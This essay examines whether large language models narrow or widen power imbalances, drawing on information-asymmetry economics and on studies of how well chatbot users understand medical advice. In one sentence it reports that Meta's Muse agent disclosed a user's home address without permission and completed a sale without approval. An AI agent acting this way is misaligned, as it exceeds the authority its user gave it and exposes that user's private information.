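# Do large language models spread knowledge or concentrate power? Information asymmetry and the two premises of the argument

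## Information asymmetry and power in a transaction

Information asymmetry exists when one party to a deal knows more than the other about something relevant to the transaction. The seller of a used car, for example, knows things the buyer does not, such as how often it has broken down. Information asymmetry also arises between patients and doctors, tenants and landlords, and citizens and officials. Economists have studied it closely since the 1970s. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the background paper to that year's Nobel prize in economics, includes cases where the customer knows more. People who buy insurance know more than the insurer about their accident risk, and borrowers know more than the bank about whether they will repay.

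Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions about leases, diagnoses and repair bills in seconds, for little or no money. Some argue that LLMs therefore reduce the imbalance of power between ordinary people and the sellers, experts and officials they deal with. Others argue that these models give a new advantage to the companies that run them and to whoever has the best model. Both views depend on a link between knowledge and power that is weaker than it seems.

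### What one side cannot see

The problem with buying a used car is hidden quality, a fact about the car that is already fixed when the parties meet. An employer who hires a night watchman faces hidden action instead, because the employer cannot see whether the watchman stays awake. A quiet night does not show that he did, since most nights are quiet anyway. Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, gives the doctor as the notorious case. Patients cannot check whether a doctor is as diligent as possible, and they cannot infer it from the result, because recovery depends partly on chance. Car repairs pose a third problem, because the owner can see that the car runs again but may never learn whether it needed the work on the bill. Economists call a good or service a credence good when the buyer cannot tell, even afterwards, whether it was necessary.

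### The market for lemons

The economist George Akerlof gave the standard account of hidden quality in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). "Lemon" is American slang for a defective car. Suppose that half the used cars in a town are good and half are lemons. A good car is worth 10,000 to a buyer and 8,000 to its owner, and a lemon is worth 4,000 to a buyer and 3,000 to its owner. Every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so if everyone could see the quality, every car would be sold, the good ones for between 8,000 and 10,000 and the lemons for between 3,000 and 4,000.

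Now suppose that only the owners can tell which is which. To a buyer, a car picked at random is worth the average:

½ × 10,000 + ½ × 4,000 = 7,000

The buyer will offer at most 7,000. But the owner of a good car values it at 8,000 and will not sell, so the good cars leave the market. Buyers can work this out, so they assume any car still on offer is a lemon and offer at most 4,000, and only lemons sell. Out of 100 cars, the 50 good ones stay with owners who value them at 2,000 less than a buyer would, so a gain of 2,000 is lost on each. The 50 lemons still sell, for a gain of 1,000 each. Two-thirds of the possible gain is lost even though nobody has lied.

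If a share *s* of the cars is good, the average car is worth 4,000 + 6,000*s* to a buyer. Owners of good cars want 8,000, so they can sell only when *s* is at least two-thirds. In Akerlof's own version, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality. At a price *p* of 2 or less, owners offer only cars of quality below *p*. The average quality of these cars is *p*/2, which makes them worth ¾*p* to a buyer, so no one buys. Above a price of 2, every car is on offer, but the average one is worth only 1.5 to a buyer. No cars sell at any price, even though for every car there is a buyer who values it more than its owner does.

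Buyers' ignorance does no damage here unless the owners know more than they do. If the owners knew as little as the buyers, an owner would value a car of unknown quality at 5,500, a buyer would value it at 7,000, and all the cars would sell. The buyers know how many cars are lemons and what each kind is worth, but not whether the particular car on offer is a lemon. The better-informed party may gain nothing from knowing more, since the owner of a good car cannot prove that it is good.

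Sellers and third parties have found ways around the problem. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller, and because it costs the owner of a good car less than the owner of a lemon, offering one is evidence that the car is good. A brand lets dissatisfied customers retaliate by not coming back. Licences similarly reduce uncertainty about the quality of doctors, lawyers and barbers. Akerlof warned that because such institutions are by nature large, "concentrations of power" can develop around them, with bad effects of their own. Critics now have roughly the same worry about LLM companies, that a cure for one imbalance may create another.

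### Credence goods

A good mechanic could solve the car buyer's problem with an hour's inspection, and time solves many other such problems. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (2011), by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, gives the examples of petrol, whose qualities everyone knows in advance; clothes, which shoppers inspect before they pay; and wine, whose quality buyers learn by drinking it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), by Darby and Karni, added the credence good, whose quality buyers can't determine by either inspection or experience.

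The seller of a credence good is usually also the person who diagnoses the need for it. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes three problems that can result. The expert may do too little (undertreatment), do more than the problem calls for (overtreatment), or do a small job and bill for a large one (overcharging). Which of these a customer risks depends on what the customer can check. Suppose a garage's customers pay only if the car runs afterwards, but cannot see the work. A dishonest owner will make the minor repair and charge for the major one, because doing the major one would only add to the costs. If customers can ask to see the replaced parts, the garage can no longer bill for work it did not do. But it can replace parts that had nothing wrong with them, and it will be tempted to if the bigger job brings more profit. The customer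 has learned something true and useful, but the fraud has only changed form. To be free of the problem, the customer would have to be able to make the diagnosis.

Incentives can also protect customers who know less than the expert. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) point out in *Credence goods in the literature* that a mechanic who earns the same profit on either repair has no reason to recommend the wrong one. The field studies they review give some idea of how often experts exploit customers when they do have an incentive to. In one experiment, a patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 dentists in Switzerland. Fifty recommended treatment, while the other 130 had the same opportunity and did not take it. In another, about 45% of taxi drivers took at least a short detour, and 11% asked for more than the correct fare for the distance they had driven. Superior knowledge therefore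 makes exploitation possible, but whether it happens depends on the expert and on what the expert stands to gain.

### Where power in a dealing comes from

A party has power in a transaction to the extent that it can set the terms or decide what the other party believes about them. Power is imbalanced when one side can do this more than the other. The sociologist Richard Emerson argued in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962) that power belongs to a relation, not to a person alone. For example, a landlord may have power over a tenant while a bank has power over the landlord. In Emerson's account, A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. B depends on A more the more B wants what A controls, and less as B finds other ways to get it.

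Those other ways make up a party's outside option, which is what it gets if it walks away from the deal. A worker with a second job offer can refuse a poor raise that a worker with no savings and no other offer would have to accept. In *The Inequality of Bargaining Power Principle*, the legal scholar Rebecca Stone (2024) adds that bargaining power depends on the parties' perceptions as well as their actual circumstances. An alternative doesn't help a party negotiate if the party doesn't know about it.

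Knowledge of the facts is therefore a source of power in its own right, and it also affects how much the outside option is worth. Stone gives the example of a customer who buys from a door-to-door salesman without knowing what the same goods cost elsewhere. Learning that price would change the customer's position. In another of her cases, by contrast, the only possible rescuer of a ship in distress demands a price equal to the value of the ship, the cargo and the lives on board. The captain may fully understand the situation and know that the price is outrageous, but he will still pay because otherwise the ship will sink.

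Power in a transaction also depends on the means to enforce a claim. A tenant may know that the landlord owes her the deposit and still lose it, if going to court would cost more than the deposit. A textbook chapter, CORE Econ's *Unit 10 Market successes and failures*, explains that the parties cannot write a contract term about something a court cannot verify. Enforcement and knowledge can partly substitute for each other. Akerlof observed that lenders in India gave credit only where they could easily enforce the contract or knew the borrower's character personally. Village moneylenders, who had that personal knowledge, charged 15, 25 and even 50 per cent, while the prime rates of the big city banks were between 6 and 10 per cent. An outsider who tried to undercut the moneylenders would have attracted the borrowers least likely to repay.

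The last source of power is control over what the other party sees. A car dealer chooses which photographs to post and which service records to mention. Stone notes that a party gains power by misrepresenting what the deal is worth to the other side, or by making the other side believe that it will do worse without a deal. A party can know more than the other side without having this control. For example, the owner of the good car in Akerlof's market knows more than the buyer but has no way to change what the buyer believes.

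Information asymmetry is therefore one source of power among several. Removing it helps the weaker party to the extent that ignorance made them weak, as it did the doorstep customer but not the captain.

### What a language model supplies

An LLM is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, and is then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. The provider is the company that builds or runs it. A search engine responds to a question with a list of pages that other people wrote, which the user has to choose from, read and compare. An LLM composes a single answer fitted to the question. A tenant can paste in her lease, ask which clause covers the deposit, and then ask for a simpler explanation. Many chatbots now run searches before they answer, which makes the difference smaller, but the model still does the choosing and weighing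 of sources that the user used to do. The Daily Economy's *The Second Information Revolution* argues that LLMs are useful because they take over this labour. Public records were always open in principle, it says, but few people had the time or means to go through them, and LLMs reduce the work of searching, interpreting and cross-referencing. In exchange, the user often sees less of where an answer came from, and some answers contain hallucinations, which are false statements that the model presents as fact.

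An answer on a screen is only information, which is different from true belief and from understanding. Suppose the tenant reads that her landlord may not deduct ordinary wear and tear from the deposit. If that is the law where she lives and she accepts it, she has a true belief, which may be enough to make her ask for the money. The landlord replies that the mark on the carpet is damage, not wear. To judge that reply, she needs to understand why the rule exists, what it doesn't cover, and which facts would defeat her claim. Without that understanding, she must go back to the chatbot or give in. She would also have had trouble telling the true answer from an equally fluent false one.

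### Three different gaps

Power exists between parties, so nobody can say whether LLMs reduce an imbalance without naming both sides. The most familiar pair is the user and the counterparty, which is whoever is on the other side of the user's deal or dispute, such as a landlord, seller, doctor, employer or insurer. Most hopes for LLMs concern the gap between these two.

There is also a gap between the user and a better-equipped user, who has a stronger model, better data to feed it, or more skill in using it. The better-equipped user may be a rival, such as another applicant for the same flat, or the counterparty, such as a landlord's managing agent with a more capable system than the tenant's. This gap depends on how much each side knows relative to the other, so a tenant can learn a great deal and still fall behind.

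The remaining gap is between the user and the provider. The provider is not a party to the dispute over the deposit, but it has some control over what the tenant sees because it shapes the chatbot's answers. It may also hold a record of what she asked. A chatbot can narrow one gap while widening another. A tenant who uses one to get her deposit back has narrowed the gap with her landlord, but she may have told the provider more about her finances than the landlord ever knew.

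## The argument that language models reduce power imbalance, and its two premises

The hope that LLMs make dealings fairer usually comes as a single thought: anyone can now consult an expert, so experts and sellers can no longer take advantage of anyone. The Daily Economy, for instance, credits LLMs with bringing "good-enough" expertise to everyone with a smartphone. The thought contains two separate claims and a conclusion:

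1. Access to LLMs leaves users knowing more of what matters to their dealings, even after counting the errors (the first premise).
2. When the weaker party to a dealing knows more, the power imbalance shrinks (the second premise).
3. Therefore, LLMs reduce power imbalances.

For one user in one dealing, the argument establishes its conclusion if both premises are true, but gives it no support if either is false. The argument fails if a tenant learns nothing from her chatbot, or if what she learns cannot influence her landlord. The conclusion may still be true for some other reason. For example, the landlord might give in to a well-written letter that the tenant had a chatbot write, even if she understood none of it.

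Most people who make the argument apply it to users in general, which makes it weaker. Suppose that 60 out of 100 users learn something from a chatbot, and that 60 are in dealings where knowledge would help them. Each premise holds for most users, but as few as 20 may be in both groups. The overlap would be small if, for example, the people who learned most already got good terms.

### Who makes the argument

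The economists Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok made a version of this argument before chatbots like ChatGPT existed. In *The End of Asymmetric Information*, an essay in the online magazine Cato Unbound (2015), they wrote that buyers and sellers now very often have "roughly equal knowledge". Their main example was used cars. Services such as CarFax sell a car's record of odometer readings, repairs and accidents for a small fee. Americans bought 40.5 million used cars in 2012, against 14.5 million new ones, and Cowen and Tabarrok thought that a market full of defective cars could not sustain so many sales. In his reply, *It's Not the End of Regulation* (2015), the economist Joshua Gans doubted that sales figures could show this, because cars had also become more durable and people richer, and either change could have raised sales.

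Another of their examples is closer to what people now do with LLMs. A phone can read fault codes from a car's diagnostic port. If a mechanic recommends a new part but the phone shows no fault, the owner has reason to doubt the mechanic's diagnosis and get a second opinion, even though she cannot diagnose the car herself.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in *Power to the people* (2025), applied the idea to LLMs. He wrote that new technologies usually reach governments and companies first, but that LLMs have benefited ordinary people most. He described an LLM as nearly expert in many fields, but also "shallow and fallible". He argued that an LLM lets an individual, who is an expert in one field at most, do things she could not do before, while a company that already employs lawyers and analysts gets somewhat better at things it could already do.

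The economist Lionel Page, in *Will AI stop us getting ripped off?* (2026), expects AI to make it harder for firms to exploit what their customers don't know or can't work out. He stresses that the information is often already available. One study he cites tracked 48,154 visitors to the websites of 90 software companies, and only 0.1 to 0.2% of potential buyers opened the licence agreement for even a second. Firms may also deliberately make their contracts hard to compare, which produces what the cartoonist Scott Adams called a "confusopoly". Page expects AI to help consumers search, understand what they are buying, and defend themselves when something goes wrong.

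The Economist made a similar case in 2025. According to Fodor, its essay cited an estimate that 25% of American consumer spending goes on products with severe information asymmetry, down from 30% in 2000. Most of those years came before ChatGPT, so other technologies, such as review sites and apps that show a taxi's route, probably account for most of the fall. A quarter of consumer spending is also a large share, given that Cowen and Tabarrok had suggested ten years earlier that the problem was largely over.

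### Four ways it can turn out

When both premises are true, the user gets better terms. Suppose a woman pays 45 a month for broadband, and her chatbot finds a rival company that sells the same speed for 30. She calls her own company, says she is thinking of leaving, and gets the price down to 32. She could do this because the chatbot's information was true and she had another company to switch to.

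A patient may learn just as much and gain nothing. Her chatbot correctly tells her about a newer treatment with fewer side effects, but the only specialist she can get to does not offer it. The first premise is true for her, but the second is false. The economist Shirley Svorny blames part of this problem on licensing. In *Asymmetric Information and Medical Licensure* (2015), another reply to Cowen and Tabarrok, she argues that physician groups have used state licensing to limit the number of physicians and the work that other clinicians may do. The usual defence of licensing is that patients can't judge doctors for themselves. If Svorny is right, licensing also leaves patients who can judge with fewer doctors to choose from.

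A wrong answer makes the first premise false while the second stays true. A garage quotes a customer 900 for a repair that usually costs 600 in her town. She asks a chatbot, reads that 900 is normal, and pays. With the right figure, she could have bargained or gone elsewhere. She may even be worse off for asking, because otherwise she might have tried a second garage.

Both premises can also be false at once. Gans observed that whoever runs a surveillance system owns what it records, so an employer could in theory use the record selectively, for example to punish a worker who can't prove that she was working. Suppose a firm dismisses a clerk because of a log of her keystrokes. A chatbot can't tell her what the log contains, since only the firm has it. And if the firm may dismiss her without giving a reason, seeing the log would not have saved her job. Gans and his colleague Steve Mann proposed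 that both parties keep their own digital record of events. The clerk would then have the facts, but she would still need a rule that let her use them to challenge the dismissal, or a rival employer who would take them into account.

### Whether both premises have to be true

A user can benefit from an LLM because what she learns weakens the other side's power over her. This kind of benefit requires both premises to hold, but other kinds do not. The history of the internet suggests that the second premise can easily fail. Jeremy Siegel, an emeritus professor of finance, predicted more than 25 years ago that easy comparison shopping would intensify price competition. Pringle (2026) reports in *AI may prove disinflationary because agents can negotiate contracts and deals* that Siegel now calls the results mixed, because consumers still had to act on what they found.

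Other benefits do not involve a counterparty. Someone with a mildly sprained ankle can learn from a chatbot how long to rest it and when to start walking again. The answer has to be right for her to benefit, but the second premise does not matter because she is not making a deal with anyone. In some of Karpathy's examples, the user does not even need to learn anything. A person who has an LLM write an app gets the app whether or not she understands the code. The "power" in his title is largely this power to do things, which is different from power over a landlord or an insurer. The two are connected because someone who can do a job without an expert depends less on experts.

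An imbalance can also shrink without the user becoming better informed. Siegel now expects AI agents to compare offers, negotiate and switch companies on their users' behalf. He thinks this could break up "inertial monopolies", businesses such as banks and insurers that keep their customers because leaving is too much trouble. If an agent moves a customer's savings to a better account, her old bank loses its power over her even if she never learns what either account pays.

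So some benefits do not require the two premises. Even when both premises hold, there may not be a net benefit, because better information can cause harm elsewhere. The economist Jeff Ely's *Let's Hope Not* (2015), also a reply to Cowen and Tabarrok, gives the example of health insurance. Suppose one of ten people will need treatment that costs 200,000, and nobody knows who. Ignoring the insurer's own costs, each of the ten can buy full cover for 20,000. Now suppose a perfect test identifies the person, and everyone can see the result. A competitive insurer will charge that person 200,000 and the other nine nothing. Neither side knows more than the other, but the person who most needed insurance can no longer get any protection from it.

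Ely concluded that an insurance market always has one of two problems. Either insurers can't tell people's risks apart, and those most likely to claim are the most eager to buy, or they can, and people bear their own risk through the price they pay. Cowen and Tabarrok had made much the same point about cancer patients in their essay. In their follow-up, *Symmetric Information Won’t Be Perfect* (2015), they accepted that risk would be pooled less and that some welfare would be lost. They also accepted that better-informed sellers can charge different customers different prices, although they thought this often benefits consumers overall.

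Even a shopper who gets good advice and lower prices can end up worse off. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) models an AI assistant that recommends the two products that are truly best for a consumer and leaves her to choose. Consumers in the model give too much weight to whichever feature stands out, price or quality. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a shopper used to pay 60 for a coffee machine worth 100 to her, a gain of 40. The assistant now shows her the same machine at 55, next to a simpler one that costs 35 and is worth 70 to her. The low price catches her attention and she buys the simpler machine, for a gain of 35. The assistant's ranking was accurate and her old machine had become cheaper, but she is 5 worse off than before. Because the result comes from a theoretical model, it shows that this can happen but not how often.

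Agents can also harm users in ways unrelated to price. Pringle cites a report in The Guardian that Muse, a personal agent from Meta, gave out a Toronto user's home address without permission while selling an item for them, and completed the sale without their approval.

### More than before, or more than the other side

The word "more" in the premises can mean more than before or more relative to the other party. Suppose ten facts bear on the dispute over a deposit. The tenant knew two of them, and with a chatbot she now knows five. The landlord's managing agent knew six and, with a better system, now knows all ten. The tenant knows more than before, but the gap between them has grown from four facts to five.

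The first premise is easiest to defend if "more" means more than before. The second is often most plausible if "more" means more relative to the counterparty. Someone who switches meanings between the premises has not shown that the imbalance shrinks. Ely made a related point about genetic tests. A patient and an insurer may both see the same test result, but the insurer also has data on how much earlier patients with that result went on to cost. Both are better informed, but the insurer may have gained a new advantage.

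How much the knowledge gap matters depends on the transaction. The managing agent can use his extra facts to answer the tenant's arguments, so relative knowledge matters a lot. Something similar happened in a study described by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, in which software agents bargained on both sides and weaker seller agents lost up to 14% of profit compared with negotiations between equals. But a customer dealing with a door-to-door salesman may need to know only what the local shop charges, and then it doesn't matter what else the salesman knows. Cowen and Tabarrok made a similar argument in reply to Ely. They wrote that Honda knows far more than its customers about what a car costs to build, but competition keeps it from earning much from that knowledge. By the same reasoning, a customer with only one possible insurer would have less protection.

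The argument also leaves open whose power over the user is supposed to shrink. The economists Fradkin and Horton write that the effects of AI agents will depend on whether the agents work within one platform or across several. An agent that can search the whole web may free a shopper from both a seller and the platform that seller uses. An agent confined to one shopping platform may help her against the sellers there while making her more dependent on the platform.

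The stronger party can also be the one who knows less. Cowen and Tabarrok's examples of information becoming more equal include cases in which a strong party catches up with a weak one. The delivery company UPS tracks when its drivers start, stop, open a door and fasten a seatbelt, and estimates that saving one minute per driver per day raises its yearly profit by $14.5 million. Employers who cannot watch their workers sometimes pay them extra so that they have something to lose if caught shirking. Closer monitoring makes that extra pay unnecessary. Cowen and Tabarrok expect employers to respond by hiring more people and taking more chances on outsiders, so some workers would gain. But those who already had the better-paid jobs would lose an advantage that came from knowing something their employer did not. A power imbalance can therefore grow while information asymmetry shrinks, which is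 why the second premise refers only to the weaker party learning more.

### What the case for concentration needs

Showing that the argument fails does not show that LLMs concentrate power. If every chatbot gave useless answers and people stopped asking, the first premise would be false, but no provider would have gained control over anyone. The case for concentration needs premises of its own:

1. Some party, such as a provider or whoever has the best model, gains knowledge that others lack, or control over what they see.
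2. The others cannot match this advantage or get away from it, for example by switching to another model.
3. The party can use the advantage to set terms or shape beliefs, and it has a reason to.
4. The power it gains is greater than the power that LLMs give ordinary people in their other dealings.
5. Therefore, LLMs concentrate power overall.

Without the fourth premise, both arguments could be right. Tenants could gain power relative to their landlords while providers gained power relative to everyone else. The arguments also partly overlap, because people who find a chatbot useful will rely on it more, which gives its provider more influence over them.

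The computer scientist Jaron Lanier set out an early version of the case, mostly about knowledge, in *Who Owns the Future?* (2013). He described "Siren Servers", powerful networked computers whose features include "extreme information asymmetry". Companies like Google and Facebook grew rich on data collected from ordinary people, who got little in return. In the chapter reprinted in Dyson and Lanier's *Share the Digital Wealth*, he argued that people should earn money from the data they supply, and that society can still choose whether to centralise influence. The scholar Shoshana Zuboff has a similar concern about what she calls epistemic inequality, the gap between what people can know and what companies can know about them. On her view, a user could learn a great deal from a chatbot and still fall further behind the company that runs it. Both accounts grew out of search engines and social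 media, so they are a precedent for LLMs more than direct evidence.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, in *Big Tech is bad. Big AI will be worse* (2023), are more concerned with who controls what people see. They argue from history that those who control information gain power. In medieval Europe, for example, the clergy and nobility used their literacy to protect their position. They worried that people would stop comparing sources and accept a single answer from a machine, with no easy way to check where it came from. They also thought that trade unions and governments had become too weak to restrain the companies. Parts of this have dated, since many chatbots now link to their sources, and Microsoft and Alphabet, which they expected to dominate, have serious competitors. More competition weakens the second premise of the case for concentration because users can switch providers,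 but each provider still shapes the answers its users see.

Acemoglu and Johnson accept that information can help the weaker side. They write that access to facts about the outside world helped end Soviet control over Poland, Hungary and East Germany. In testimony to the US Senate, Acemoglu (2023) said that generative AI could help an electrician diagnose rare faults by drawing on similar cases. But in The Geneva Observer's *History Already Tells Us the Future of AI*, Acemoglu and Johnson write that although AI could make workers better informed and more independent, the big developers strongly prefer to build AI that replaces them. In 2026 Acemoglu still thought the outcome was open, and argued in *Automation Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn’t Have To* that AI need not increase inequality if society redirects it towards helping workers.

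Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI could concentrate power even if no one is misled or exploited. They start from the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that central planners can't collect all the local knowledge they need. For instance, the manager of one café in a chain knows what her neighbourhood likes. As long as only she can hold that knowledge, it is better in their model for her to own the café's equipment too, because she will then put more effort into the business. But if AI can record what she knows and pass it on, headquarters can own both the knowledge and the equipment.

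Whether it should depends on two numbers. Let *λ* be the factor by which her extra effort becomes more productive when headquarters runs all the cafés together. Let *α* be the share of that effort's value, without such coordination, that she could produce on her own. In their model, central ownership creates more value whenever

*λ* > 1 + 3*α*

If the manager could produce a fifth of the value alone, *α* is 0.2, and central ownership is certain to be better once coordination makes her effort more than 60% more productive. If she could produce nothing alone, any gain from coordination is enough. She may know as much as before, but she loses her bargaining position because she is no longer the only one who knows it. This result concerns which arrangement produces more. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also discuss conditions that could still favour local control.

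Karpathy was optimistic, but he named a condition under which he too would expect power to concentrate. He wrote in April 2025 that money could not buy a better ChatGPT, and that Bill Gates used the same model as everyone else. If money could ever buy a dramatically better model, he expected that large organisations and rich people would pull ahead, and that rich people's children would have better AI tutors than other children. He thought that larger models and longer computing time were making this more likely, while distillation, which trains a small, cheap model to imitate a large one, was making it less likely.

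## The first premise: whether users of language models end up knowing more

People usually expect LLMs to inform their users because LLMs do very well in exams. An exam score measures what a model can work out from a complete, well-written question. The first premise is about the user, who has to describe the problem, read the answer, decide whether to believe it and then act on it.

### Where an answer can get lost

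Suppose a woman wakes up with a swollen, painful calf. The model would identify a blood clot as a possible cause if she gave it all the facts. But she types only that her leg hurts and that she went running yesterday, so its answer may be that she has strained a muscle. If the answer does mention a clot, it may come third in a list of four possibilities, and she may settle on the strain. Even if she believes she has a clot, she may wait until after the weekend to see a doctor.

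The first premise is about what users believe and understand after using a model, which is different from the information the model contains, the output it gives them, and what they then do. Much of the research measures the model's information or output instead. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* (Wang, RW and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 286 studies available by July 2025. Of these, 52 had no human participants, and in another 85 people only rated the chatbots' output or supplied material to compare it with. The remaining 149 studied people, and about half of those had fewer than 100 participants.

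### Good models whose users did no better

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, followed the same medical problems from the model to the user's decision. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

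The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024 and assigned them at random to four groups. Three groups used an LLM (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Participants imagined that the scenario was happening to them, chose a course of action, and named the conditions they had considered. Each person did at most two scenarios, and each group gave 600 answers.

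The table gives the share of cases in which the model or the participant named at least one condition on the doctors' list.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with LLMs, though fewer than half of the control group named one. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action. About 43% of these answers were right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The models alone chose the right action in 56.3% of cases on average, so users had less correct advice to draw on here than when naming conditions.

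Part of the loss happened because users left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only some of the facts needed, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

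The rest of the loss happened when users chose among the model's suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, 34.0% of which were on the doctors' list. Users' final answers contained an average of 1.33 conditions, 38.7% of which were on the list. Picking from the model's suggestions at random would have worked almost as well. One participant explained their choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another held back some symptoms and later used them to test the model's suggestions.

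Laypeople may be unable to tell which answers are good. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) had five physicians and ten laypeople rate chatbots' answers to patient-style questions. The physicians' ratings clearly separated the better chatbots from the worse ones, but the laypeople rated all of them favourably. The ChatGPT answers that physicians thought most accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. Fifteen raters are too few to settle the matter, but the result is consistent with the larger trial.

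The participants in that trial were not ill. They earned £2.25 each and had little reason to keep asking questions. A real patient can answer a chatbot's question about whether her swollen calf is warm by touching it, whereas a participant has only the scenario to go on. The patient may also be frightened, which could make her more or less careful. The scenarios covered common conditions, which people may recognise without help, and an LLM might help more when the illness is rare.

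Tests without human participants did not predict these results. Bean and colleagues gave the models exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while the people using it had a success rate below 20%. They also replaced the participants with LLMs playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real people did, and they did poorly on different scenarios.

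### Whether newer models have closed the gap

GPT-4o is now several generations old. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but thought it unclear whether real users would do better with them. The models had little room to improve at naming conditions from a complete scenario, and more room to improve at getting the facts from users and making the right answer stand out.

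Doctors get the facts by taking a history. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the doctor's diagnosis from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the one finally accepted in 66 cases. A chatbot that answers whatever the user types leaves history-taking to someone who does not know which symptoms matter.

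The same paper describes a recent test of OpenAI's ChatGPT Health. In more than half of the emergencies, the service recommended seeing someone within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. In borderline cases, its advice also shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when the description included relatives or friends playing down the symptoms. These figures may depend partly on the method. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reran part of the test on several leading models and found that the failure rate changed with how the question was put. In another test, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, GPT-5.5 gave the most acceptable answers to questions about breathing problems, but all three models treated some acute cases as less urgent than they were.

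Those tests show what newer models say, but they had no users who could misunderstand it. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) does involve patients, who prepare for an upcoming medical appointment by talking to an AI in the Google Health App. But its three groups all use the AI, with different background instructions, so the comparison can show which instructions work best but not whether patients are better prepared with the AI than without it. The newer evidence therefore does not establish that the gap has closed, though we also can't assume that figures from 2024 describe what people get from a chatbot now.

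The gap is probably smaller when the user can give the model all the facts at once. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten studies. In one, GPT-4 rewrote pathology reports in simpler language, and patients' comprehension scores rose from 5.23 to 7.98 out of 10. None of the ten was a randomised trial, so the size of the gain is uncertain. A plausible reason for it is that a pathology report already contains the facts the model needs, so the patient doesn't have to decide what to mention. A tenant who pastes in her lease has the same advantage, unless the dispute depends on something the lease doesn't record, such as the state of the carpet when she moved in.

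### Learning from a chatbot and learning from a search

Learning a subject is different from finding out one fact, and effort seems to matter for it. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes an experiment in which people researched a question online with either ChatGPT or a search engine. The ChatGPT users reported less mental effort, but the search engine users appeared to explore the material in more depth. The paper also describes a study in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT said they felt more engaged but scored lower on a test than students who had studied in the usual way.

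Feeling informed is therefore weak evidence of being informed, which is a problem for research that relies on what users report. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) tested a chatbot that helps voters compare parties. Users largely agreed that they had gained more understanding of politics, with a median rating of 5 out of 7. But people who used chatbots every day had 2.42 times the odds of reporting a larger gain than people who rarely or never used them, and people who liked AI also reported larger gains. Frequent users may have learned more, or they may have rated their gains more generously, and researchers would need to test users' knowledge before and after to distinguish the two.

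*Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) looks at changes in political knowledge separately from changes in confidence. It concludes that users' engagement and political efficacy (their sense that they can understand and influence politics) matter more than the model's explanations. If that is right, much better explanations could still do little for users who only skim them.

The most favourable results come from studies of students. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* pooled 12 trials with 955 students and found that LLM learning aids raised knowledge by 0.53 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 70th percentile. However, results varied so much between trials that a new one could be expected to find anything from a loss of 0.81 standard deviations to a gain of 1.88, and the review rated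 the certainty of the evidence as very low. *The calculator analogy* mentions four larger reviews from 2025 that also found gains overall. In one, the gains were largest for knowledge and skills and smaller for students' independence.

It is hard to say how much of this carries over to consumers. A nursing student has a syllabus, a teacher who corrects mistakes, and an exam to pass. Someone looking up one clause of an insurance policy has none of these and wants to stop as soon as she has an answer.

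### Advice that changed spending but not understanding

Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, studied a case in which people's behaviour changed although their understanding hardly did. When households come to expect more inflation, they change their spending and saving much less than standard economic models predict. Gorodnichenko and Heil suspected that people may not know how to act on the belief. Someone who expects prices to rise could buy a car now, pay down the mortgage, or move savings out of a bank account, and may do none of these.

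In July 2026 they surveyed about 4,000 Americans and divided them at random into four groups. One group saw the actual figures for past inflation. Another talked with an AI assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and what it meant for their spending and saving. A third got both the figures and the conversation, and a control group got neither. Everyone then answered questions about their beliefs and spending plans, and said how they would divide an imaginary windfall among different kinds of assets.

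Using four groups separates the effect of a belief from the effect of advice about it. Comparing the group that saw only the figures with the control group shows how people respond to a changed belief without advice. Comparing the group that saw the figures and talked to the AI with the group that only talked to the AI shows how people respond with advice. In an invented example, the figures raise expected inflation by one point, with or without advice. People without advice then plan to spend 20 dollars more a month, to buy before prices rise, while people with advice plan to spend 10 dollars less. The belief changed by the same amount in both cases, so the difference in spending comes from the advice.

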